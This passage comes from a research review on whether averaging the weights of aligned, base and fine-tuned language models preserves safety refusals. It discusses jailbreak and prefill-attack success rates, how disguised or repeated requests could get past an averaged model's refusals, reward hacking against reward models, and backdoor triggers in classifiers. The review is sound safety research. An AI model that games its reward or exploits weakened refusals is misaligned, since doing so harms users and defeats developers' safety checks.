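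But at least a third of the jailbreaks still worked on the averaged models, and in the worst cases two-thirds or more did. Qwen2.5 did better with well-chosen settings than with the moving average, and better still with safety examples. Kim and colleagues give no WildJailbreak scores for the aligned models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether averaging recovered nearly all of the original resistance or only a small part.

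It is also unclear whether averaging with the aligned model produced the gain. In the formula as Kim and colleagues write it, the aligned model's share of the average is multiplied by η at each step. With η = 0.25, that share falls below one part in a million after ten steps, and fine-tuning on Dolly takes hundreds of steps. The average would then be almost identical to the latest weights.

The results make more sense if each training step starts from the averaged weights. In that case, averaging with η = 0.25 makes every step a quarter shorter, much as a lower learning rate would. The experiment would then be evidence for gentle fine-tuning, which the team had already shown to be safer, and weaker evidence for averaging itself. A simpler test in the same paper avoids this problem by averaging the finished fine-tuned model directly with the original aligned model. The attack success rate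 fell as the aligned model's share rose to one half, and general ability stayed fairly steady. This agrees with the results of Farn and colleagues.

### Averaging models from before and after RLHF

In the experiments so far, the earlier model was the safer one, but Lin and colleagues averaged a pair in which the later model was better aligned. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B (the model at λ = 0), then trained it with RLHF on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness (the model at λ = 1). RLHF raised the reward (the reward model's score), but the model lost some of its abilities, which is called an alignment tax. Averaging the two models recovered some of the lost abilities.

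Lin and colleagues found that, for a given reward, averaging kept more of the model's earlier abilities than nearly all the alternatives they tested. These included stopping RLHF early, penalising changes to the weights, restricting training with LoRA, and training the model to stay close to its earlier outputs. They also tried mixing pre-training text into RLHF, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data. This did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation.

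However, no method removed the trade-off, because the reward still fell as the earlier model's share of the average grew. Lin and colleagues recommend a mixing coefficient of 0.2, reporting that it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, that keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made, so their claim is hard to reconcile with the falling reward in their main comparison. A developer would need to check the reward before relying on this coefficient.

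Lin and colleagues explain the good trade-off by feature diversity. Suppose that two classifiers each rely on n features of the input and that s of these are the same for both. Each feature is unreliable and misleads with probability p. If both classifiers do the same task, averaging them raises accuracy by

F(√2 × (1 − p) × n / √(n + s)) − F((1 − p) × √n)

where F is a function that rises with the strength of the evidence. The first term is the accuracy of the average and the second is the accuracy of either classifier alone. With n = 16 and p = 0.2, a single classifier has evidence of strength 3.2. An average of two classifiers with no features in common has 4.5, and if they share half their features it has 3.7. If they share all 16, it has 3.2 again and averaging gains nothing. For example, one classifier may recognise dogs by their shape and another by their fur, and an unusual photograph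 is less likely to mislead both.

When the two tasks have nothing in common, the formula no longer applies and the gain is zero. Lin and colleagues suggest that language abilities and alignment lie between these extremes. Both depend on good representations of words, which a network's early layers supply, so averaging those layers should help most. They tested this by averaging one third of the network at a time. Averaging the first 8 of the 26 layers raised both the reward and the scores on language tasks.

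They then developed a method that divides the network into three blocks and gives each its own mixing coefficient. It fixes the mean of the coefficients and searches for the combination that makes high-reward answers from the RLHF model most likely. When they applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained on preferences, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers over a strong reference 9.32% of the time, up from 8.10%. The reading comprehension score rose from 37.47 to 38.93.

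The theory explains how averaging can improve two abilities at once, but it gives little reason to expect refusal to survive. For unrelated tasks, it assumes that each model contributes nothing to the other's task, so averaging cannot do harm. The falling reward shows that real models do interfere with each other. If the earlier model strongly tends to comply with a request, averaging brings in that tendency along with the useful features.

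Lin and colleagues' measurements also don't show whether averaging keeps aligned behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They scored alignment by reward and by preferences between answers, and did not measure refusal rates or test jailbreaks. A reward that combines helpfulness and harmlessness can stay high while refusals weaken if the model becomes more helpful elsewhere. The language tests include material unlike the RLHF data, but they test the abilities that averaging was meant to recover, not aligned behaviour.

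### Averaging models that all had alignment training

Averaging is more likely to keep a behaviour if every model in the average has already learned it. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) combine different alignment goals by training a separate copy of one instruction-tuned model for each goal, using reinforcement learning, and then averaging the copies. Changing each copy's share of the average changes the balance between the goals without further training.

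The method depends on a version of linear mode connectivity for rewards, in which the averaged model must score at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the individual models' scores. For example, if one model scores 8 for completeness and another scores 4, their equal average should score at least 6. The averaged models met this condition in the experiments with language models.

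Rame and colleagues compared averaging with training a new model for every balance of goals, which requires more computation. For news summaries, they used one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured how far each method's range of results fell short of an ideal point, so lower figures are better. Averaging scored 0.367 and separate training 0.340. For summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

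These results strongly support averaging as a low-compute way to balance goals, but meeting the condition would not be enough to make a model safe. Suppose the reward is the share of harmful requests refused, and one model refuses 98% of them and another 50%. Their equal average would meet the condition by refusing only 74%. The condition also concerns mean scores on a given set of test prompts. In these experiments, the prompts came from the same kinds of task as the training, so the results do not directly show how averaging affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

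*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) tested averaging on inputs unlike the training data, but for reward models rather than models that talk to users. During RLHF, the language model's answers gradually become less like those the reward model was trained on. The language model may then find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. A reward model that handles unfamiliar answers better should be harder to exploit.

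The team trained several reward models on the same preferences but with different settings, data orders and starting checkpoints, then averaged their weights. They tested the averaged models on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by language models other than those that produced the training data. The averaged models were more accurate on these pairs than the separate models, but the differences were small. When the team averaged two reward models, all the scores were between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

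The benefit was much larger when a language model was trained against the averaged reward model. An AI judge preferred its summaries to those of a model trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more reward models also delayed reward hacking, although averaging ten instead of six did not raise peak quality. Averaging checkpoints from a single training run worked less well, because the checkpoints were too similar for averaging to correct their errors.

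Ramé and colleagues explain the robustness with a simplified two-layer network in which the first layer detects a feature and the second uses it. Suppose that a fraction p of training runs learn the feature. Averaging the outputs of many runs gives the feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights instead scales the feature by p in each layer, so its final strength is p². A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a strength of 0.81, while one that 20% learn keeps only 0.04. Averaging weights therefore weakens the quirks of individual runs much more than the features most runs share.

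An experiment with faulty data fits this account. The team swapped a quarter of the preference labels, marking the worse summary as the better one. Averaging weights reproduced fewer of these errors than averaging outputs, and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

This reasoning is encouraging for refusal only when all the models have learned to refuse. Refusal is then a shared feature and should survive, while accidental features from each training run fade. In the same simplified network, a feature shared by two equally weighted models keeps its full strength. If only one of them has learned to refuse, refusal keeps a quarter of its strength, compared with half if the models' outputs were averaged. The argument therefore favours averaging safety-trained models with each other, and counts against averaging an aligned model with one that never learned to refuse.

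*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) extended averaging from reward models to the language models themselves. RLHF normally penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence between the outputs of the trained and starting models. A strong penalty protects earlier abilities but limits the reward. WARP averages weights in three stages to improve this trade-off.

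In the first stage, the model trains with a penalty for differing from a moving average of its own weights. This average shifts 1% of the way towards the current weights at every step. The starting model makes up 37% of the average after 100 steps but almost none of it after 1,000, so the model can gradually move further from where it started. In the second stage, WARP merges several models trained separately in this way, using SLERP on their task vectors. The third stage moves the merged model part of the way back towards the starting model, much as WiSE-FT does, and the result can be the starting point for another round.

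In tests on Gemma 7B, the procedure gave higher rewards than the other training methods at the same KL divergence. The second stage best fits the case for averaging because all the models it merges have had RLHF. The third stage merges in a starting model that has had only instruction tuning, which lowers the reward but keeps the result closer to that model. As with Lin and colleagues' results, a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence does not show that the model refuses unfamiliar harmful requests.

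### More selective repairs

Later methods also use the aligned model to restore safety, but try to transfer less of that model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds on the finding that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers removed this direction from the weights of aligned models, and the models then complied with harmful requests. The 2026 method instead writes the aligned model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned model. If refusal is as concentrated as the earlier finding suggests, a developer could restore it without partly undoing everything the model learned from its new task.

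*HyperSafe* (2026) questions whether developers should change the fine-tuned weights at all. Changing them can damage what the model has learned, may require a copy of the original aligned model, and still involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Its method leaves the weights alone and is designed to recover safety while the model is running.

Research on the safety basin suggests that the direction of a weight change affects safety, as well as its size. *AsFT*, a method for safer fine-tuning, uses the line through the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model. Moving the aligned model along this line preserved its safety, while moving it at right angles to the line quickly made it less safe. This supports averaging a task fine-tune with its aligned parent, because averaging shrinks any harmful movement away from the line. The result may also mean that an aligned model can move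 a short way towards the unaligned one and stay mostly safe, although it must lose its safety before it reaches the unaligned model.

MergeAlign, a method from 2025, combines a vector from training in a specialist domain with a vector from alignment training. Suppose that both vectors start from the same pre-trained base θ₀. The merged weights are then

θ₀ + a(θ_domain − θ₀) + b(θ_aligned − θ₀)

where a and b are the shares of the two vectors. If the shares add up to one, this is a plain average of the specialist and the aligned model. This resembles the method of Farn and colleagues, but with equal shares it keeps only half of the alignment vector, whereas theirs keeps all of it. A specialist that has had no alignment training also has no refusals of its own to contribute, so good results from averaging an aligned model with its own fine-tune cannot be assumed to carry over.

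## The case that averaging weakens aligned behaviour

The pre-trained base was never trained to refuse requests, so averaging it with the aligned model should weaken refusals as the base's share of the weights grows. The least firmly established refusals should fail first, and these are likely to be refusals of unfamiliar requests, which alignment training did not cover directly. The averaged model could therefore score as well as the aligned model on ordinary safety tests but be less safe on unusual inputs.

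This argument is much weaker when a developer averages an aligned model with a version of it fine-tuned for a task, because averaging moves the fine-tuned weights back towards the aligned model.

### Why weakly held refusals should fail first

A simple calculation shows the reasoning. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. For some harmful request, let a be the amount by which the aligned model scores the start of a refusal above the start of a compliant answer. Let b be the amount by which the base prefers the compliant answer. If averaging the weights had the same effect as averaging these scores, with the aligned model at λ = 1, the margin in favour of refusing would be

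λa − (1 − λ)b

The average leans towards refusal when a/b exceeds (1 − λ)/λ. This means a must exceed b/9 when λ = 0.9, but b when λ = 0.5.

Suppose b is 2, and a is 8 for a blunt request. An equal average has a margin of 3 and still usually refuses. If someone disguises the request and a falls to 1, the aligned model still leans towards refusing, but the equal average has a margin of −0.5 and leans towards complying. A test that used only blunt requests would not detect this change.

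Even the blunt request becomes riskier if the attacker can try repeatedly. If the model can only refuse or comply, a margin of 8 means a 0.03% chance of compliance on each attempt, and a margin of 3 means 4.7%. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is under 1% with a margin of 8 and 62% with a margin of 3. Hu and colleagues found that averaging a model with its base makes its answers more varied, which helps with creative writing but could help an attacker who keeps trying.

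Real models may lose refusals faster or more slowly than this. In the two-layer network that Ramé and colleagues used to explain averaged reward models, a feature found only in the aligned model keeps λ² of its strength, which is 81% at λ = 0.9 and 25% at λ = 0.5. On the other hand, a base model does not always favour compliance. Its training text contains many refusals, and it may answer a harmful request with something useless.

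### A safety test at every mixing coefficient

Hu and colleagues tested this kind of averaging on Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They averaged each model's official pre-trained and aligned versions at intervals of 0.1 in λ. They mainly wanted to repair calibration, but found that some averages were also more accurate than either original model. They suggest λ = 0.5 as a default.

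They also ran two safety tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B across the whole range. These were ToxiGen, which concerns hateful statements about minority groups (higher scores are better), and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge (lower scores are better). The table also gives results on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as writing at least 400 words.

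| λ | Gemma: ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval | Qwen: ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 20.9 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 31.6 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 58.0 |
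| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 71.4 |

Averaging Gemma with its base model, with a 10% weighting on the base, cut its ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2, about two-thirds of the way down to the base's score. The weighted average of the two models' scores would be 82.1. Instruction following fell by less than a point. At face value, this is a serious warning, because a developer could check that the averaged model still follows instructions and not notice that it had lost most of its safety. Qwen's ToxiGen score fell just as abruptly, although its instruction following also dropped by nearly 15 points.

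### What the ToxiGen score measures

Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of "generative toxicity", which would mean that it measures how much hateful text a model writes. The dataset can also test whether a model recognises hateful text. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, built it for hate-speech detection, with a test set that human raters had checked. *Eureka* (2024), a study of how to evaluate large models, distinguishes a generative test, in which the model continues a prompt and a classifier judges what it writes, from a discriminative test, in which the model only labels a statement. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) used ToxiGen as a generative test, with 500 hateful prompts for each minority group.

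Hu and colleagues evaluated their models with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program. The harness's description of its *ToxiGen* task reads "Classify input text as either hateful or not hateful." *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which used the same program, reports the result as mean accuracy. If Hu and colleagues ran the standard task, as seems likely, their scores measure how often each model labelled a statement correctly and don't directly measure what it would write.

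The scores at the lower end of the range support this interpretation. Gemma scored 43.2 at every λ from 0 to 0.3, then 43.3 at 0.4 and 0.5. The ToxiGen test in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) has 940 items, so 43.2% is 406 correct answers and 43.3% is 407. A model's tendency to write hateful text would be unlikely to stay so constant while its instruction-following score more than doubled. More probably, these models gave nearly every statement the same label, and that label was correct 43.2% of the time.

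Always giving the opposite label would then be correct 56.8% of the time, close to the 58% that both models' averages scored at λ = 0.9, so those averages may be little better than a constant answer. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and the share of hateful statements in the test set would confirm or refute it.

On this reading, averaging damaged the model's ability to tell hateful statements from harmless ones, at least in this format. This matters for safety because a model that cannot recognise hate speech is less likely to refuse to write it. Recognition is still different from refusal, though, and one can rise while the other falls. In *Eureka*'s discriminative test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and several Claude models scored poorly, largely because they often refused to label the statements.

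*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it reports ToxiGen, as a measure of general usefulness, alongside separate measures of safety. When the aligned Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on harmless instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.0% to 24.7%, but its ToxiGen score stayed at 57.2. Llama-3.1-8B's ToxiGen score fell from 53.3 to 44.9 as its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. The ToxiGen score therefore sometimes changes along with refusal, but a developer could not rely on it to detect when refusal is lost.

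Their figures also cast doubt on the sudden drop between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9. The aligned Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.2 in their test and 82.8 in Hu and colleagues' test. This gap probably comes from how each team ran the test, perhaps from whether it put the statements in the chat format that the aligned model was trained on. Hu and colleagues' averages scored about 58, close to the 57.2 that the other team measured for the fully aligned model. If Hu and colleagues used the chat format for the official aligned models but not for the averages, the format alone could have produced much of the drop. Their description of the safety test does not specify the prompts, so this remains possible.

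The ToxiGen results are thus weak evidence that averaging reduces refusal. They are no better as evidence that refusal survives.

### Whether an average can be less safe than the base

Hu and colleagues' results do not fully support their claim that any average is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". All nine Qwen averages scored below the pre-trained base on ToxiGen, by between 1.0 and 2.5 points. On WMDP, where a higher score means more hazardous knowledge, 15 of the 18 averages across the two models scored higher than their base.

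These differences are small, and the ToxiGen ones may have little to do with safety. The rise in hazardous knowledge is probably part of a general improvement in knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the averaged Gemma model (λ = 0.4) scored 44.3%, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the aligned model.

A stronger objection is that a model's danger depends on how well it uses its knowledge. The Gemma base passed 19% of the IFEval tests, and the average at λ = 0.9 passed 76%. If that average had lost its refusals, it would be much more useful to a criminal than the base. An average can therefore be more dangerous than either parent if it combines the aligned model's helpfulness with the base's lack of refusals.

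The team's point about open models is more persuasive. Anyone can already download the base model, so publishing an average may give a skilled attacker little that they could not already make. However, a company that offers the public the average instead of the aligned model may still be giving its users a less safe product. The aligned model is the right baseline for that decision. Hu and colleagues themselves call for thorough safety testing before anyone deploys an average.

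### Instruction following as a comparison

Following instructions is clearly a trained behaviour that the base model mostly lacks, so the IFEval results also show what happens to such a behaviour when the base has a weight of 0.1 in the average. In the table, the "proportional mix" is 0.9 times the aligned model's score plus 0.1 times the base's.

| Model | Pre-trained base | Aligned model | Average, λ = 0.9 | Proportional mix |
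|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.9 | 70.4 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.4 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.3 | 80.6 | 77.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.7 | 41.2 | 26.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.9 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 73.0 | 39.2 | 66.5 |

Gemma-3-12B was unusual in losing less than a point. Five of the seven averages scored below the proportional mix, whereas none of Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP averages did. Llama lost almost half its instruction-following score, but its accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 50.7% to 51.0%. This matches the argument's prediction that averaging preserves abilities that both models have and weakens behaviour that only the aligned model has.

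The size of the loss is uncertain because IFEval scores vary oddly between merging methods. At λ = 0.6, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.4 with SLERP and 32.7 with linear averaging, although the two methods scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro. Something about the test runs may have affected the IFEval scores. The scores are more consistent at λ = 0.9, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 56 or 57 with all three merging methods.

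*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result from training. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on instructions from the Dolly dataset, with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the mean score on 18 language tasks from 49.32 to 45.54; with the penalty, the score was 49.31. But the penalty also prevented nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, where the win rate was 0.01% for the base model, 2.28% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.04% with the penalty.

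Averaging may affect refusal differently from instruction following. IFEval requires a model to satisfy exact conditions throughout an answer, and a small disturbance can break one of them. A refusal can succeed in its first few words, which might make it easier to preserve but also easier to get around.

### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, observed that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a finding known as shallow alignment. Bach and colleagues summarise this finding and look for its cause. A refusal often begins with words such as "I cannot", and after those words even a pre-trained base model is likely to continue refusing. But if the answer begins with "Sure, here is", the aligned model's next-token probabilities are close to the base model's, and it often continues with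 the harmful answer.

Bach and colleagues compared the predictions of the aligned and pre-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B as they answered harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 by the nineteenth token. The team's explanation is that early tokens influence all the later ones, so the weights that control them get a training signal from many predictions at once, while later tokens contribute mostly to their own predictions and get a weaker signal.

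Most of the learned refusal is concentrated in an answer's opening tokens, so if averaging in some of the base model's weights changes how the answer begins, the rest of it offers little protection. The aligned model's preference for refusing may be strong enough to survive averaging on blunt requests, but may be too weak to survive on unfamiliar ones.

Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They found about 45 for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones at the start of an answer, and about 35 and 25 further on. These counts are weak evidence of incomplete safety training. Any difference between two models makes some tokens base-favoured, because probabilities add up to one, and the most common ones here were punctuation and formatting. The team also compared the base of Llama-3.1 with an aligned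 model from the earlier Llama-3 release, so some of the differences may be unrelated to alignment.

Their intervention on these tokens is more informative. They used prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. When the attacker supplied four tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer 47.5% of the time. The team then lowered the score of every base-favoured token in proportion to the base's preference for it:

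new score = aligned score − α × (base score − aligned score)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Collecting the terms gives

new score = (1 + α) × aligned score − α × base score

This is the formula for averaging the two models' scores with λ = 1 + α, so for these tokens the method moves past the aligned model, away from the base. Attack success fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. Averaging with the base moves in the opposite direction, which suggests that it would make prefill attacks easier.

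The team also trained models to behave this way, using a teacher that combined the two models' scores with λ = 1.2 and penalised base-favoured tokens. With longer harmful openings, the success rate of prefill attacks fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of GCG, an adaptive attack, fell from 51.0% to 0.4%, although the original rate varied widely.

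In both experiments, the team combined the two models' scores, not their weights, and never used a λ below 1. Combining weights can have quite different effects. When Hu and colleagues moved Gemma-3-12B's weights past those of the aligned model, its IFEval score fell from 77.1 to 71.4 at λ = 1.2 and to about 10 at λ = 2. The aligned models were also so vulnerable to long prefills that averaging could hardly have made them much worse on that attack. Testing attacks that the aligned model usually resists would better show how much averaging weakens it.

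### Merging with an unsafe model

A similar risk arises when developers combine several fine-tuned models and one of them is unsafe. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods can pass on a model's misalignment along with its expertise. To prevent this, they generated examples of safe behaviour and of specialist tasks, and used both to choose how to combine the models. The safety examples matter because choosing λ by task score alone can make the average less safe, as happened with Farn and colleagues' DARE and SLERP averages.

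An unsafe fine-tune may do more damage than a pre-trained base with the same share of the weights, because it may have learned to comply with harmful requests, while the base simply hasn't learned to refuse them. That would make b larger in the calculation above. Someone can also publish weights designed to make a merged model harmful.

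## Whether a low-loss line between two models preserves behaviour

Models fine-tuned from the same weights are often linearly mode connected, meaning the loss stays low on the straight line between them. This suggests that every average on the line still works as a model, which is one reason to expect averaging to be safe. But researchers measure the loss on a chosen set of inputs, and an average can do well on those while refusing fewer harmful requests than the aligned model.

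### The loss barrier

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined the property by means of a barrier. Let L(θ) be the loss, or the error rate, of a model with weights θ on some dataset. The barrier between two models is

max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁) − ½[L(θ₀) + L(θ₁)]

The error barrier between two models is the highest error anywhere on the line between them minus their mean error. If the models get 10% and 12% of answers wrong and the worst weight average on the line gets 25% wrong, the barrier is 14 points. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced averages and treated two models as connected if the barrier was below 2 points.

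"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested how much the random order of training images matters. Two copies of an image classifier were trained on the same images in different orders, and their weights were then averaged in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the two models. When the copies were made before any training, error along the line rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest network. When they were made after 3% of training for one network, or 20% for a larger one, error stayed low along the whole line. This is good evidence that averaging works only when both models start from the same partly trained network.

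The formula suits two models with about the same loss, a condition that *BUMP* (2026) includes in its definition. An aligned model and its pre-trained base do not meet this condition on harmful requests. Suppose the aligned model answers none of them harmfully, the base answers 80% harmfully, and the rate changes linearly between the two. The formula gives a barrier of 80 − 40 = 40 points. A common variant compares each average with a proportional mix of the two models' losses, much as Rame and colleagues did with rewards. This variant gives a barrier of zero here, even though an equal average of the two models would answer 40% of the requests harmfully.

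### Why the choice of data matters

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines connectivity relative to a given dataset. For language models, that dataset is often ordinary text. For example, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports the loss barrier along with perplexity on WikiText, which measures how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia. A model could lose all its refusals without doing worse on that test.

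Adding a few harmful requests to the test set would not help much. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 prompts wrong but correctly refuse all ten harmful requests in the set. If the averaged model answers all ten harmfully and does equally well on the other prompts, its error rate is 11% instead of 10%. The barrier is one point, so the models still count as connected under the 2-point rule.

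Experiments on image classifiers show that a path between two networks can keep ordinary loss low without preserving robustness to adversarial images. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) joined an ordinary classifier to one trained to withstand adversarial images, using a curved path whose bend was trained to keep the ordinary loss low. The ordinary loss had no barrier along this path, but the loss on adversarial images did.

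Zhao and colleagues also joined two classifiers that had a backdoor: a small pattern in the corner of an image made them give a label chosen by an attacker. The pattern worked at least 98% of the time on both classifiers. A tenth of the way along the path between them, it worked 1.1% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was 88%, about the same as at the ends. A behaviour that both models shared had almost disappeared with little change in ordinary accuracy. Refusal could be at similar risk, since it is also a response to particular inputs that ordinary tests may leave out. However, Zhao and colleagues had trained the path on 2,500 clean images, which may have removed the backdoor. Fine-tuning on the same images removed it almost as well, so the result does not show that plain averaging would remove it.

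### Connected models can share a bad strategy

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that the barrier on familiar inputs can still carry information about unfamiliar ones. They studied versions of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The versions all started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of a new final layer.

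The versions did similarly well on ordinary test sentences but differed on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words, and so to conclude from "the lawyer thanked the judge" that the judge thanked the lawyer. Juneja and colleagues compared the five versions that best avoided this shortcut with the five that relied on it most. Versions within each group were well connected, but barriers separated the groups, even on ordinary test sentences. The team found similar clusters among models trained to recognise paraphrases.

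These results weaken the assumption that a shared pre-trained ancestor guarantees a low-loss line between two models. They also suggest that a barrier is a useful warning that the models may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The absence of a barrier is less informative, because the versions that relied on the shortcut were connected to each other. A low-loss line can therefore join two models that are both wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

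Performance on unfamiliar inputs can also change along a connected line. Along the line between two versions that relied on the shortcut, loss on HANS was clearly lower than at either end, although accuracy did not always improve. The two clusters also differed somewhat in their accuracy on ordinary sentences, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering may reflect this difference rather than behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

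### Why the converse does not follow

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) propose a reason for such barriers. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, two classifiers that both ignore the background of a photograph are similar in this respect. They conjecture that if two models are not linearly connected, even after allowing for swapped units, they must use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks.

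In one experiment, researchers added a small box to training images, with its position indicating the correct label. The classifier learned to rely on the box, and they then fine-tuned it on images without boxes. With a small learning rate, the fine-tuned model stayed connected to the original by a low-loss line and kept using the box. When 60% of the original training images had boxes, this fine-tuning left the model with 98.7% accuracy when the box was in the right place and 17.5% when it was in a random place. When the researchers replaced the picture but kept the box, the model still gave the label indicated by the box 90.1% of the time. A method that deliberately created a loss barrier between the two models during fine-tuning broke the reliance on the box, and accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%.

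This is mildly encouraging for averaging an aligned model with its task fine-tune. If the task training was light, whatever produces refusals may still be largely in place, and averaging could restore the refusals. It is less encouraging for averaging an aligned model with its pre-trained base, because light alignment training may also have left the base's behaviour in place. Both inferences rest on an analogy with small image classifiers.

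The conjecture implies that models with the same mechanisms are connected, but it does not imply the converse, which Lubana and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim. They point out that the average of any two solutions to a set of linear equations is also a solution, however differently the two work.

A toy model of refusal shows why. Let x₁ be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if it contains alarming words and 0 if not. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and should output 1 to refuse and 0 to answer. Suppose that in the training data, every harmful request contains alarming words and no harmless one does. A model with weights (1, 0) depends only on harm and a model with weights (0, 1) depends only on words, but neither makes any errors on this data. Their averages have weights (1 − λ, λ), which add up to 1, so the training loss is zero along the whole line.

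Suppose someone disguises a harmful request, so that x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The first model outputs 1 and refuses, the second outputs 0 and complies, and the average outputs 1 − λ. For a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program, the outputs are 0, 1 and λ, so the second model refuses when it should answer. All of these models have the same training loss.

### Smooth lines between language models

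Recent work on large language models agrees that lines between related models are often smooth. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that developers can average an instruct model, which answers directly, with a thinking model, which reasons at length first, because both come from one pre-trained base. It defines connectivity by task loss. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found that accuracy and loss changed smoothly between base and post-trained models. The shape of the loss curve depended on the text used to measure it, because the two kinds of model have lower loss on different kinds of text.

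Behaviour can change along a line between two models even when loss stays low. *MI-Distillation* (2026) averaged reasoning models with instruct models and compared the averages' written reasoning. Averages with similar mixing weights (λ) reasoned in similar ways, but the reasoning changed steadily from one end of the line to the other. If refusal changes in the same way, a developer cannot assume that an average of a model that refuses and one that does not will still refuse.

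### The safety basin

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) directly measured refusal along the line from the pre-trained base model LLaMA2-7B to its aligned version, LLaMA2-7B-chat. It tested averages at 20 steps with the first 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

Because the two models expect different chat templates (the fixed text placed around a user's request), Peng and colleagues ran the whole test twice, once with LLaMA2's template and once with none. The aligned model was much safer than the base in both tests. With the template, the attack success rate stayed at the aligned model's level for some distance towards the base. This is the most direct evidence that mixing in a small share of the base model's weights can leave refusals of blunt requests intact. It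 seems to conflict with the sudden fall in Hu and colleagues' ToxiGen scores at λ = 0.9, but those scores probably measured recognition of hate speech rather than refusal.

The base end of the line is harder to interpret. With the chat template, the base model often repeated the template's safety instructions, which counted as refusals because they matched the judge's list of phrases. This error made the base model look safer than it was, and it may have done the same for some averages near the base.

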